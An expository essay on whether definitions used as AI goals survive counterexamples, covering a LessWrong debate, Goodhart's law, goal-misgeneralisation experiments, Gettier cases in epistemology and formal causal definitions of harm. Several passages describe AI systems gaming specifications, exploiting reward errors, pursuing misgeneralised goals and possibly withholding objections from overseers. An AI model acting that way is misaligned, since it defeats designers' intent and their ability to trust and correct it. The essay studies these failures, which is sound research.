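# Can the Definitions Used to Give AI Its Goals Withstand Adversarial Counterexamples?

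## What a definition has to survive when it becomes an AI's goal

An AI system needs a way to tell success from failure, and its builders usually supply one in the form of a definition. The definition may be a formula that scores outcomes, a list of forbidden actions, a checklist for a good answer or a set of labeled examples. It is always finite, and it stands in for an idea its makers have in mind, such as harm, helpfulness or leaving the surroundings much as they were. This idea is the target concept, and a counterexample is a case that the definition and the target concept classify differently. Counterexamples especially matter in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because a capable system that looks for whatever scores best under a definition may well get its best score from a counterexample.

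### A dispute on LessWrong

In June 2022 a member of LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed the risks of AI, opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* for basic questions about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Two commenters there argued about definitions.

One commenter proposed an AI whose ultimate aim is to play a kind of game with people. It discusses morality with them, builds moral theories with as few paradoxes as possible, draws up the plans those theories prescribe, and asks people to approve the plans. The other commenter objected that the words in this description were vague. The proposer did not think this mattered much, because an AI of the near future could write definitions at least as good as a human's and could automate the way people improve them, which is to propose a definition, look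 for objections, and revise it.

The sceptic replied that human objections were irrelevant, because a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would see flaws that no person had seen. Where a human can point out one flaw, the sceptic expected it to find dozens or thousands. Patching flaws as they turned up would fail, because nobody could react quickly enough once the system had begun to use one. The definition would therefore have to be robust from the start. The sceptic granted that a definition might be robust without a proof, but saw hardly any way for people to know that without one.

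The proposer had a good answer to this. If a superintelligence can find more objections, then a definition it has revised in response to them has been tested more thoroughly than any human definition, which is a reason to prefer it. An objection also isn't enough by itself to defeat a definition, because the AI may judge the objection weak or find that every rival definition faces worse ones. People often treat definitions this way. For example, a statute with a known awkward case is often still the best one available.

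The sceptic argued that people could trust a superintelligence to resolve the objections only if it were aligned, meaning that it wanted what they want. But if they had an aligned superintelligence, they would not need the plan. The proposer replied that a language model need not be aligned to write a decent definition, any more than it need be aligned to hold a conversation. The sceptic then asked what was wrong with the plan "have the AI do good things, and not do bad things". A third commenter answered that this is only a property one hopes a plan will have, like the advice to keep a reactor at the correct temperature. The proposer answered that "good" is much harder to define safely at the first attempt than "reason" or "worry", and that the routine of objection and revision could be applied to "good" as well.

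The proposer is right that a system can be skilled at writing and criticising definitions whatever its goals are. But that skill doesn't determine what the system will do with a flaw it finds, and the dispute conflates two roles. A critic is a person or system that looks for counterexamples and reports them. An optimiser searches for whatever scores best under the definition, so it may act on a counterexample without reporting it. The point that objections can be outweighed is sound when people use a definition to sort cases. It is much weaker when a system is optimising for the definition, because the optimiser may pick the one case that people overlooked, however odd. The sceptic's dilemma overlooks the possibility that a system whose motives nobody can vouch for may still produce objections that people can check for themselves, though it may also withhold the most useful ones.

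### Conditions, lists and examples

The forum essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* picks out three kinds of definition from philosophy that bear on machine learning. An intensional definition gives conditions, as in "a bachelor is an unmarried male". An extensional definition lists the members, such as the countries of the European Union. An ostensive definition points to examples and leaves the learner to generalise, which is how most children learn the concept of a dog.

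All three ways of defining a term have counterparts in AI. A programmer who writes a rule or a formula defines by conditions, one who writes a list of permitted actions defines by listing, and one who trains a system on labelled pictures defines by pointing. These methods fail in different ways. A list is reliable for the cases on it but useless for new ones. Conditions apply to every case, including those nobody had in mind when choosing the words. Examples work only if the learner generalizes from them as the teacher would, and any finite set of examples can be generalized in more than one way.

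The essay gives the example of someone who has only ever met small black dogs and has never seen anything else that is small and black. The test "is it small and black?" sorts everything in that person's world correctly. In a place with black rocks and white poodles, the same test counts the rocks as dogs and the poodles as something else. The rocks are false inclusions, which the definition lets in although the target concept excludes them, and the poodles are false exclusions, which the definition shuts out although the concept includes them. The essay calls "small and black" a distinction rather than a definition, because it separates dogs from other things in one environment without capturing what people mean by a dog. This difference explains why a test with a perfect record can fail as soon as the surroundings change. Carrying a concept correctly into new surroundings is a separate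 research problem, called concept extrapolation. But a machine that receives a distinction as its goal will use it exactly as it would use a definition, so it is convenient here to call both definitions.

Finding a counterexample to a definition requires someone who can recognise the concept without relying on the definition. In an old story, Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds, and Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* observes that Plato did not stop to consider whether a plucked chicken might be human. He already knew it was not, so he changed the definition to match. Where people cannot tell whether a case fits the concept, or disagree about it, they have a dispute about the concept and do not yet have a clear counterexample.

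Diogenes criticised Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped by showing everyone a plucked chicken, and the definition improved. An optimiser given the same definition and told to fill a lecture hall with humans as cheaply as possible would have exploited the flaw by filling the hall with plucked chickens.

When a definition describes what a system should bring about, false inclusions are usually the dangerous errors, because the system acts on what the definition includes. A false exclusion then tends to mean only a missed opportunity. False exclusions become the dangerous errors when the definition describes what the system must avoid. For example, if a definition of harm leaves out a harmful plan, the system can carry out that plan.

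### Three meanings of "robust"

Both sides on LessWrong wanted definitions that stand up to objections, but "robust" can mean at least three things, some much harder to achieve than others.

- No counterexample exists. The definition and the target concept agree on every possible case.
- A stated critic with a stated budget finds no counterexample. The critic might be five specialists with a month to spend, or a program that may try a million cases.
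- Counterexamples may exist, but the damage from any of them stays below a stated bound.

The sceptic asked for proof that no counterexample exists, while the proposer offered a definition that had survived a very able critic's objections. Neither mentioned limiting the damage a counterexample could do, although the remark that some objections are weak hints at that idea.

The best kind of robustness is for no counterexample to exist, because then no critic can find one and none can do damage. It is also the hardest to establish, since a proof needs a precise statement of what it proves, and by assumption nobody has yet stated the target concept precisely. People can observe whether a definition survives a critic, but the result applies only to that critic and the resources it had. It is only weak evidence about how the definition would hold up against an optimiser that is cleverer than the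 critic or can try more cases. A bound on damage allows the definition to be wrong, but it requires a second definition, of what counts as damage and how to measure it. The usefulness of the bound depends heavily on whether this second definition is easier to write than the first. It may be, as it is easier to say how much money a system can spend than whether it spends it wisely.

### Why a rare error is enough

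A good record on ordinary cases gives little assurance that a definition has no counterexamples. Suppose a definition of an acceptable plan wrongly accepts one plan in a million and makes no other mistakes. A tester who draws 10,000 plans at random and checks them all by hand has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding a mistake, and will very probably pass the definition as sound.

Now let a system search through ten million plans, drawn independently from the same pool. The number of false inclusions that it should expect to meet is

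10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

The chance that it meets none is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000, which is very nearly e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The definition is as accurate as before, but the number of tries has grown.

A system whose search finds a false inclusion will not necessarily choose it. The danger depends on whether wrongly accepted plans tend to score higher than correctly accepted ones on whatever further measure the system uses to choose, such as speed or profit. Suppose the definition accepts 1 per cent of all plans, so that the search finds about 100,000 acceptable-looking plans, ten of them accepted by mistake, and the system carries out the one that scores highest. If the score is unrelated to the mistake, the system chooses a false inclusion about once in 10,000 searches, which is not much of a worry. If every false inclusion outscores every correctly accepted plan,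 the system chooses a false inclusion in practically every search.

There is often reason to expect that plans a definition wrongly accepts will also score well. When the definition serves as a limit, it rules out shortcuts, which tend to score well, so a plan that slips past the limit keeps the advantage of the shortcut. For example, pretending to have done a job usually takes less effort than doing it. When the definition is itself the score, as with a mark for the quality of an answer, a case that it overrates ranks higher because it is overrated. In either case, the error affects what the system does only if the system can carry out the plan it picks and no separate safeguard stops it.

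The arithmetic also assumes independent draws, but real plans resemble one another and errors come in clusters. Ten million small variations on one safe plan may contain no false inclusions, but a search that follows rising scores can move towards a cluster of errors and reach it in far fewer than a million tries. The one-in-a-million figure is also an average over some pool of plans, and a capable system can search outside that pool.

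### Measures under pressure, and goals learned wrongly

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the score is a reward, a number the system receives for what it does. The system's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next action based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward, so the system may learn to exploit any errors in the reward.

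The same problem is known outside computing as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they make the measure a target. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* gives the example of a nail factory. The weight of the nails a factory produces is a fair way to tell whether it is productive or idle. But if weight becomes the objective, the managers can meet it by making heavier nails that are no more useful. Researchers call the equivalent in AI specification gaming, where a system satisfies its specification as written in a way that its designers neither foresaw nor wanted.

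A system can learn the wrong goal even when the definition is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed between episodes. It received a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert player visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a player that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative rewards directly and would have done better by standing still. The rewards were correct throughout, but during training "visit the spheres in order" and "follow your partner" had required the same behaviour, and the agent had learned the wrong goal of the two.

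Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only when a system can still do what its designers intended but competently does something else. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability rather than goal misgeneralisation. Their definition requires only that the agent's behaviour fits a goal, not that the agent represents one internally.

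In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent from monsters but earned no reward. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem, so more varied training fixed it without any change to the reward. The experiments used small artificial worlds, and they show that the failure happens but do not measure how common it is.

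The two kinds of failure call for different repairs, and a fairly simple way to tell them apart is to check how the definition scores the bad behaviour. The nail factory's objective gives the heavy nails a high score, so the objective needs changing. The reward for visiting spheres gives the agent's behaviour a low score, so rewriting the reward would not help. The test is harder to apply when the definition consists of examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which the model evaluates a sum with exactly two unknowns after asking the user for their values. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it would ask what 6 was. The ten dialogues alone fit "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well, so one could fairly blame the examples. But the prompt also included a written instruction to give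 the answer once the value of every variable was known, and the model still asked for a value it already had.

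## Knowledge: a definition that philosophers have tried to repair since 1963

For more than sixty years, philosophers have tried to define knowledge by carrying out the LessWrong proposer's routine of objection and revision by hand. They want conditions that a person meets in every possible case of knowing something and in no other case. Possible cases count as much as actual ones, so a critic can refute a proposal with an invented story. No proposal has won wide acceptance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026).

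### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

The best-known definition holds that a person S knows that P if and only if

- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

The third condition, justification, excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does. A belief is justified, roughly, if the person has good enough support for it, even if they have never put that support into words. Textbooks often call this three-part definition traditional, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a convenient fiction, because it was mainly the definition's twentieth-century critics who set it out.

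Edmund Gettier made the most famous attack in 1963 with *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, a paper built around two short cases. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever a person correctly deduces from a justified belief.

In one of the cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith is therefore justified in believing that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he is justified in believing that too. But unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket. The belief he deduced is true and justified but isn't knowledge, so the case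 is a false inclusion.

Cases like this are older than Gettier's paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who mistake a mirage for water and, when they reach the spot, happen to find water under a rock.

### Two repairs

Smith reasoned from a falsehood, so an obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that S doesn't infer the belief from anything false. This handles Smith's case, but many beliefs involve no inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of James, who sits in a park and sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that looks exactly like a dog, and James doesn't know such robots exist. A real dog is a few feet away, hidden from his view. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true and justified, and he did not infer it from anything false, but it is true only by luck.

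Another repair is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. The usual counterexample is Alvin Goldman's 1976 fake barn case. Henry drives through a county where people have put up barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. In one version, there are three fronts for every real barn. Henry, whose eyesight is excellent, happens to look at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. Most philosophers say that he doesn't know that it is a barn.

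A reliabilist can reply that Henry's belief isn't justified, because his eyesight, however good elsewhere, is right about barns only one time in four in this county. But then the definition has to specify how large an area to count. Henry is nearly always right about barns across the country, right a quarter of the time in the county, and always right on the few yards of road beside the real barn. If the reliabilist chooses the area by first asking whether Henry knows, the definition can't be used to decide whether he knows. The verdict that Henry lacks knowledge also seems less secure than the verdict in the robot case, because Henry is looking at the barn that makes his belief true.

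### Zagzebski's recipe

Linda Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that such repairs fail because they all define knowledge as true belief plus some further condition, x. She assumes that x is closely tied to truth but doesn't guarantee it. Her argument then goes as follows.

1. Since x doesn't guarantee truth, there is a possible belief that meets x fully, to the degree knowledge requires, and is false.
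2. The belief is false by bad luck. If some feature that one could describe in general terms explained the error, the definition could rule that feature out, and x would then guarantee truth after all.
3. Now change the story so that some further fact, unconnected with x, makes the belief true. The belief meets x exactly as well as before.
4. The definition now counts the belief as knowledge. But the belief is true only because good luck has cancelled bad luck, so it isn't knowledge.

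The recipe is easy to apply to a definition that combines both repairs above, so that x requires a method that is right at least 999 times in 1,000 and no inference from anything false. A woman wakes at night, hears a patter on the skylight and believes that it is raining. Her ear for rain is accurate enough to meet the standard, but tonight the sky is dry, and the sound comes from a pipe that has burst above the window for the first time in the history of the house. Her belief meets x and is false. If a drizzle too fine to hear is also falling, her belief is true and still meets x, but she doesn't know that it is raining. Raising the standard to 999,999 in a million would make cases like the burst pipe rarer but not impossible, and one possible case is enough for a counterexample.

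Zagzebski used the same argument against Alvin Plantinga, who held that a true belief is knowledge when the believer's faculties are working properly, in surroundings that suit them, according to a design aimed at truth. In her counterexample, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair in dim light and believes that her husband is in the living room. She has made this judgement many times and is nearly always right, but this time the man is her husband's brother, who she has good reason to think is in Australia. Her belief is still true, because her husband is sitting unseen on the other side of the room. Plantinga could say that Mary's eyes weren't working well enough, but they were working as well as they usually do. If knowledge requires them to work better than that, people know far less than Plantinga supposed.

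A repair popular in the 1960s and 1970s required that no further evidence would undermine the belief if the believer learned of it. Zagzebski's answer depends on what counts as further evidence. If every fact counts, no false belief can pass, because some fact will always count against it, and so x guarantees truth. Otherwise, the recipe works again. Suppose Dr Jones has excellent evidence that her patient has virus X. He has all the symptoms, which fit no other known virus, and very high levels of antibodies against X. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and an oddity of the patient's body has kept his antibodies high since an old infection. Now suppose he has also caught virus X, but too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or the test, so that Dr Jones is right, but not because of anything she has observed.

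### Ways of escaping it

One way to escape the recipe is to choose an x that guarantees truth, which makes the separate requirement of truth redundant. Zagzebski notes that few philosophers have accepted that justification guarantees truth. If it did, an undiscovered virus could make a careful doctor's belief unjustified.

Escaping the recipe has a different drawback when x isn't meant to capture good reasoning. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief must be sensitive, meaning that if P were false, S would not believe it. A false belief can never be sensitive, since P is false and S believes it anyway, so the recipe can't find the false belief it needs to start from. The condition also agrees with most philosophers' judgments in all the cases above. For example, if there had been no drizzle, the woman would still have believed that it was raining, so she doesn't know. But suppose you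 post a letter on Monday and believe on Friday that it has left the postbox. Most people would say that you know this. Yet if the letter had stuck to the inside of the box, you would still believe that it had gone, so your belief isn't sensitive. Sensitivity rules out the lucky beliefs, but its errors are false exclusions, because it also rules out some ordinary knowledge.

A definition can also escape the counterexamples by loosening the tie between x and truth. Perhaps Plato, Spinoza, Kant and Hegel were all justified in their metaphysical theories, though most of those theories were false. Someone who says that whichever of them happened to be right had knowledge already allows knowledge to depend heavily on luck, and so can accept Gettier's cases as knowledge too. This position is consistent, but it gives up much of the reason for distinguishing knowledge from lucky guesses.

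Zagzebski also considers adding a clause about luck itself to the definition. I doubt that this helps much

Adding a clause that rules out luck does not by itself repair the definition of knowledge. If the clause leaves "luck" undefined, it only restates the verdict on Gettier's cases. If it instead relies on conditions that usually but not always exclude luck, the same recipe can produce new counterexamples.

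### When the theory may be right

The recipe produces stories, but we rely on intuition to judge that they are not cases of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists share that judgment. Brian Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, asked why this intuition should settle the matter. People's intuitions about probability are often wrong. In some experiments, for example, they judged that two things together were more likely than one of them alone. Slavery also seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, clashes with many intuitions, but moral philosophers rarely treat one clash as enough to refute it.

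Weatherson judges a philosophical theory on four counts. It should agree with most intuitions about cases, avoid unacceptable theoretical consequences, analyse a significant concept in significant terms, and be simple. Justified true belief does badly on the first count, but he thinks it may do better than its rivals on the other three. People once called whales fish and corrected themselves because a more useful classification was available. He thinks it possible, "although perhaps not likely", that they should also correct their judgment that Gettier's cases are not knowledge.

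His best evidence is that intuitions about knowledge conflict with one another. Many people find all of these plausible:

- Two people with the same evidence know the same things.
- We know many things about the world around us.
- Some possible victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do, and few true beliefs about their surroundings.
- Whatever anyone knows is true.

But if the victims have the same evidence as we do, they know what we know, and so have many true beliefs about their surroundings. This contradicts the third claim, so no definition can be consistent with all four.

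This shows that we must give up some intuitions about knowledge, but not that we should give up Gettier's. Weatherson himself reports a reply from the philosopher Peter Klein, that some justified true beliefs are true in a way connected with their justification, while others are true by coincidence. If so, "justified true belief" groups together two unrelated kinds of thing, and the definition only looks simple. Weatherson finds this persuasive at first sight, and it is a better argument than the bare intuition because it explains what the definition gets wrong.

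The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues more generally that a counterexample shows either that the theory is false or that intuition is a poor guide to such cases. But simplicity matters less in a definition that sets an AI's goal than it does in philosophy. If a definition permits an outcome that the people setting the goal would reject on reflection, its simplicity doesn't make up for that.

### Whose intuitions?

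Philosophers might also be wrong about what other people think. Weatherson cites a 2001 study in which Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that not everyone shares the intuition about Gettier's cases. Later cross-cultural replications did not reproduce this result, so the study is weak evidence that the concept of knowledge varies between cultures.

Another case suggests that ordinary speakers don't always follow the standard definition. In this case, by Colin Radford, Albert thinks he is guessing on a history quiz, but he gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death and many other correct answers. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, which would make the case a false exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) suggesting that many ordinary speakers agree with Radford.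 Some philosophers reply that Albert has a belief he is unaware of, and others that he doesn't know the date.

### Cases that nobody has settled

Sometimes there is no right answer about whether a word applies, so a definition has nothing to match. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019) that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that came back to life after dying. Nothing people have said about cats so far determines whether such a creature would be a strange cat or a member of a new species.

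Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make "tall" more precise by choosing a height, because they know where the doubtful cases lie. With open texture, they don't know in advance where doubt will arise. For a long time nobody needed to ask whether "mother" meant the woman who produced the egg, the one who carried the child or the one who raised it. Then reproductive technology made it possible for the first two to be different women, and people coined new terms.

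Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, which they think science can define exactly, in gold's case by atomic number. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this, but they point out that classification depends on purpose, since a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges. Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann didn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what we can know. The objection matters because someone unsure whether the revived animal is a cat may just need more facts about it.

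If a term really has open texture, its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies in some unusual cases, so those cases aren't counterexamples to a definition. When a definition covers them anyway, its writers have decided how the term applies, possibly without noticing.

### How far the recipe reaches

None of this proves that knowledge has no definition, let alone that no concept can be defined. Zagzebski's recipe works on definitions that combine success with a fallible way of achieving it, when the concept also requires that the way explain the success. A definition of "prime number" leaves no room for luck in this way. The recipe also doesn't settle the separate philosophical dispute over harm.

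The way definitions of knowledge fail is evidence against the idea that knowledge is only a loose family of similar cases. Weatherson, following William Ramsey, points out that when a concept is that loose, critics should easily find members that lack one of the listed conditions, as Wittgenstein did with games. But nearly all the counterexamples to definitions of knowledge meet every condition without being knowledge. Radford's Albert is a disputed exception.

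Some concepts have also become much sharper. Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann contrasted the open texture of empirical concepts with the closed texture of mathematical ones. Mathematicians proved theorems about area and polyhedra long before they had rigorous definitions of either. According to *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, later definitions sharpened such terms until no open texture seemed to remain.

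## Harm: a formal definition built to answer known counterexamples

The history of defining harm resembles that of defining knowledge, except that in 2022 two groups of researchers gave harm mathematical definitions, partly so that machines could apply them. "Do no harm" is an obvious limit to place on an AI system. But a program that picks drug doses or steers a car may have only a definition of harm, without the understanding that lets a doctor notice when the definition is wrong.

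### Better off without it

The best-known definition is the counterfactual comparative account, which Richens, Beard and Thompson describe in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) as the most widely accepted. It holds that an act or event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened without that act or event. The paper supports the account with the example of someone who steals half of your lottery winnings. You may still be rich, but the theft has harmed you, because you would have been richer without it.

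The account fails in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where a second cause would have done the same harm if the first had not. In a case by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. Batman would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, which is a false exclusion.

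Omissions cause the opposite problem. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though most people would say that Batman only failed to do him a favour. Exempting all omissions would go too far, since a neighbour who promises to water your plants and lets them die does seem to harm you. Philosophers are still arguing about this, and *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) replies to a new defence of the account by Justin Klocksiem.

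Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue, in a separate exchange with Neil Feit, that the account lets a harmful act leave a person much better off than a beneficial alternative would. This can happen because the account compares each act with what would have happened otherwise. An act that leaves her with 10 harms her if she would otherwise have had 11, and an act that leaves her with 2 benefits her if she would otherwise have had 1. Feit rejects some of the counterfactual reasoning behind the argument.

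Bradley concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Lawmakers can't easily do the same, since the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act uses "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They thought the notion could be saved, because most of the trouble came from a crude idea of causation that other researchers had already improved.

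### What a causal model is

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Each variable stands for one feature of a situation, such as whether Batman has a heart attack. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and those values make up the context. Every other variable has an equation that sets its value from the variables it depends on. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so the context determines the value of every variable.

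To find out what would have happened if some variable had been different, you delete its equation, put in the value you want, and recalculate whatever depends on it. In Batman's case, let 1 mean yes and 0 mean no:

- H: he has a heart attack.
- C: the cannonball hits his body.
- S: the heart attack kills him. S = H.
- K: the cannonball kills him. K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0.
- D: he is dead. D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1.

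In the story, H and C are both 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If H were 0 instead, S would be 0, but K would be 1 and Batman would still be dead. The heart attack therefore fails the usual test of causation, which is whether the outcome would have been different without the event.

Beckers and colleagues use a more careful test of actual causation, which Halpern had developed earlier. An event, rather than some alternative to it, is an actual cause of one outcome rather than another if

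- AC1: the event and the outcome both happened;
- AC2: there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if you hold them at the values they actually had and switch to the alternative event, you get the other outcome;
- AC3: no part of the event would have been enough by itself.

The heart attack satisfies AC2. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, so K was 0. If we hold K at 0 and set H to 0, Batman lives. AC3 rules out causes with irrelevant parts, but it has no effect here because the event involves only one variable.

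### From causation to harm

The definition of harm adds two things to the causal model. The first is a utility for each outcome, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is for the person. The second is a default utility, d, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An event harms her if

- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below d; and
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than one with a higher utility.

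The event strictly harms her if it also meets H3, which requires that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have left her at least as well off as she is.

Suppose Batman's utility is 1 if he is alive and 0 if he is dead, and d is 1. H1 holds because his actual utility of 0 is less than d. H2 holds because the heart attack caused an outcome with utility 0 rather than one with utility 1. H3 holds because without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him, and that outcome, which also has utility 0, is no worse than the actual one. The definition therefore correctly implies that the heart attack strictly harms him.

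The default utility d handles the golf clubs counterexample. Suppose Robin's utility is 0.5 without the clubs and 0.6 with them. Batman's decision not to give him the clubs meets H2, but if Robin had no reason to expect them, d is 0.5 and H1 fails. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, d is plausibly 0.6, and Batman has harmed him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

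The definition needs the contrast in H2 as well as the default. Some diseases allow only temporary relief, so a patient with one is still below the default of being healthy after successful surgery. The surgery hasn't harmed him, because nothing else would have left him better off.

### The car and the fence

Bob's self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Bob would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. His car steers into the safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. The utility is 1 if Bob is uninjured, 0.5 if the fence injures him and 0 if the cars collide. The default utility is 1.

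Let F be 1 if the car steers into the fence and CH be 1 if it hits the stationary car. The actual values are F = 1 and CH = 0, and Bob's utility is 0.5. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. To test H2, we hold CH at its actual value and set F to 0. The car then hits neither the fence nor the other car, and Bob's utility is 1. Steering into the fence therefore caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1, so by H1 and H2 alone, the car harmed Bob. But H3 fails, because if CH is not held fixed, a car that doesn't steer hits the stationary car and Bob's utility is 0. The full definition therefore doesn't count the steering as harm.

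So the car harmed Bob without strictly harming him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. The verdict of harm depends on imagining a car that drives straight at an obstacle and doesn't hit it. It is strange to blame the manufacturer for not achieving that, but the distinction between harm and strict harm makes the verdict much more acceptable.

Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the obstacle. This adds a third option, F = 2, with a utility of 1. Compared with that option, the car's action meets H3, since 0.5 is less than 1, so it strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right, but their model does show, as they claim, exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about.

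### Measuring how much harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson kept the counterfactual comparative account and turned it into a measurement. Someone first chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm of an action is then the average, over everything that might be true of the person, of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken).

The maximum means that gains for some people don't cancel losses for others.

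Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so the survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, so the survival rate is also 0.8. But nobody who takes treatment 1 would have done better without it, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and the proportion is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the patients it kills are as likely as any others to have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

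Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's expected utility, minus the default's, always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Treatment 1 has benefit 0.3 and harm 0, and treatment 2 has benefit 0.4 and harm 0.1, so both gain 0.3 over no treatment. A system that maximises expected utility therefore ranks them equally. To make the system prefer treatment 1, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets the extra weight given to harm.

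A made-up investment case shows why penalising variance isn't a substitute for penalising harm. Alice has invested $80, and her return averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, add a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that penalises variance never chooses the extra $10, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. One that penalises harm heavily enough takes the $10.

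### What outcome data can't reveal

Richens and colleagues' main theorem concerns what they call factual objectives, which are scores that depend only on the circumstances, the action taken and the outcome. The rewards used in ordinary reinforcement learning are of this kind. The paper calls an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. (This differs from strict harm under H3.) According to the theorem, for any factual objective there is some distribution shift (here, a change in how actions lead to outcomes) after which maximising the objective can select a strictly harmful action, even if the system fully retrains. The theorem assumes that, for the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each is better for the user than the worst outcome of any other.

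An example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose half of all patients recover untreated, and half recover with drug A. In one hospital, drug A does nothing. In another, it cures everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have recovered. Trials in both hospitals give the same figures, so a factual objective must give drug A the same score in both. But the drug's harm is 0 in the first hospital and 0.5 in the second. Suppose drug B also has a 50 per cent recovery rate, and its harm is 0.25 in both hospitals. Whichever drug the objective scores higher is the more harmful one in one of the hospitals.

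By contrast, a system that maximises utility minus λ times harm never chooses a strictly harmful action, for any λ above zero. But this is guaranteed only if the system reasons about counterfactuals from the correct causal model. Here, that means knowing which hospital it is in, which it can't learn from the trials.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using an upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. If the only outcomes are survival and death, the proportion of patients whom a treatment kills and who would otherwise have lived can't exceed either the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it. This bound is safe, but in their example it is 0.2 for both treatments, so it can't distinguish between them as the measure was designed to do.

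The theorem is also narrower than it sounds. It shows that a bad shift exists, but not how likely one is. In the proof, the system chooses among options that don't include the default. If the default is available, an objective that rewards only taking it is factual and never selects a strictly harmful action, since the default has no harm compared with itself. Nobody would want such a system, because it would give up every benefit, but the theorem as worded doesn't account for it.

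### Lowering a drug dose

Richens and colleagues applied the measure to a published model of how the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, affects patients' symptoms. Other researchers had fitted the model to randomised trials. The default was no drug. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose than that can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the average improvement.

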